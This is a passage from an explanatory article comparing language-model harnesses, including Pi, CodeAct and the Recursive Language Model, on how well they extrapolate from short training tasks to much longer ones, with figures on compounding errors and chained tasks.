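- In Pi, a typical coding assistant, the model uses a command line and can hand jobs to further copies of a model.
- In the Recursive Language Model, or RLM, the model writes code that can itself call a language model on any piece of the text, as often as needed.

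The bare model often earned higher rewards than the harnesses in training but usually did worse on the long tasks. The RLM learned more slowly, but its score on long tasks closely followed its score on short ones. As with the position encodings and the dropout experiment, choosing a system by its results inside the training range would often have meant picking one that did worse on longer problems.

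The CodeAct harness did well when a program could find the answer without understanding the text, for example by following the edges of a graph, but struggled when the task required reading and judging each piece. The Pi harness often learned habits that worked only on short texts, such as reading a fixed set of sections or copying out long lists by hand. Like Bradley's rule that stops after three objects, these habits give perfect results in training and fail on anything larger.

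Zhang and colleagues attribute the RLM's success to its calls being "locally in-distribution", meaning that each call gets a short, familiar kind of input even though the whole task is new to the system. When a text is eight times as long, the code loops over eight times as many pieces, each similar to those seen in training.

The researchers define "in-distribution" loosely, in a footnote, as any input a language model can respond to reasonably, whether or not it resembles the training data. This risks repeating Dietterich's argument that any success is interpolation in a suitable representation. They do provide two independent checks. First, they compared the main model's transcripts on long tasks with those from training and found that the harnesses reused much the same text, while the bare model's answers differed more. Second, in the labelling task, where the correct labels are known,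 calls on single pieces were about as accurate in long tasks as in short ones. Similar transcripts were not enough by themselves, since Pi's were also similar and its results still fell.

### Extrapolation or a way round it

Whether this counts as extrapolation depends on whether we consider the whole system or the neural network inside it. The system extrapolates by a factor of eight, training on 32,000 tokens and succeeding on 256,000. But the network only receives inputs of familiar lengths, and an ordinary program loop, which runs 80 iterations as reliably as 10, handles the additional size. Similarly, Bradley's local network denoises each cell of a picture from a small block around it, and summaries let a small transformer solve Sudoku with a short context.

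The RLM isn't told how to divide the text, so it still has to learn in training a division that doesn't depend on length. Pi's results show that a model can fail to do so. The rule it learns is now in the code it writes rather than in the network's internal calculations, so a researcher can at least read it.

Errors still compound when the calls are short. If one error spoils the answer, 80 calls that are each 99 per cent reliable produce a correct answer only 45 per cent of the time. The RLM can stay accurate on longer problems only if each call is very accurate or a few mistakes don't spoil the final answer.

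Zhang and colleagues separated these effects in one test. They chose 87 tasks that an RLM with a specially trained 27-billion-parameter model solved 97.5 per cent of the time, and joined them in random chains of four, where each correct answer unlocks the next task. If compounding errors were the only effect, the system would complete about 90 per cent of the chains. This figure is probably a little high, because the researchers selected tasks that this model had already solved.

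| How the system worked through the chain | All four tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One continuous transcript | 55.2% |
| With a hint to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the system | 47.2% |
| After training on examples of doing so | 77.5% |

The model could solve each of the four tasks individually, but its score fell by about 35 points when it worked through them in one continuous transcript, a loss that the difficulty of the tasks doesn't explain. Starting afresh for each task recovered more than half of the loss, but only after training, and the hint alone lowered the score further. The same training reduced the success rate of an ordinary version of the model, which could not reliably solve the single tasks, from 19.3 to 9.9 per cent.

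Training on short tasks also taught the system fairly specific skills. Zhang and colleagues tested it on eight other collections of long tasks that did not share a method with the training tasks. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the RLM's average score rose from 15.3 to 22.3, about the same as the 22.6 of the bare model without this training. For the stronger model, the average rose from 46.1 to 48.5, and three of the eight scores fell slightly. The smaller model learned to divide its work less often, calling on another model in 36 per cent of its runs after training, compared with 50 per cent before.
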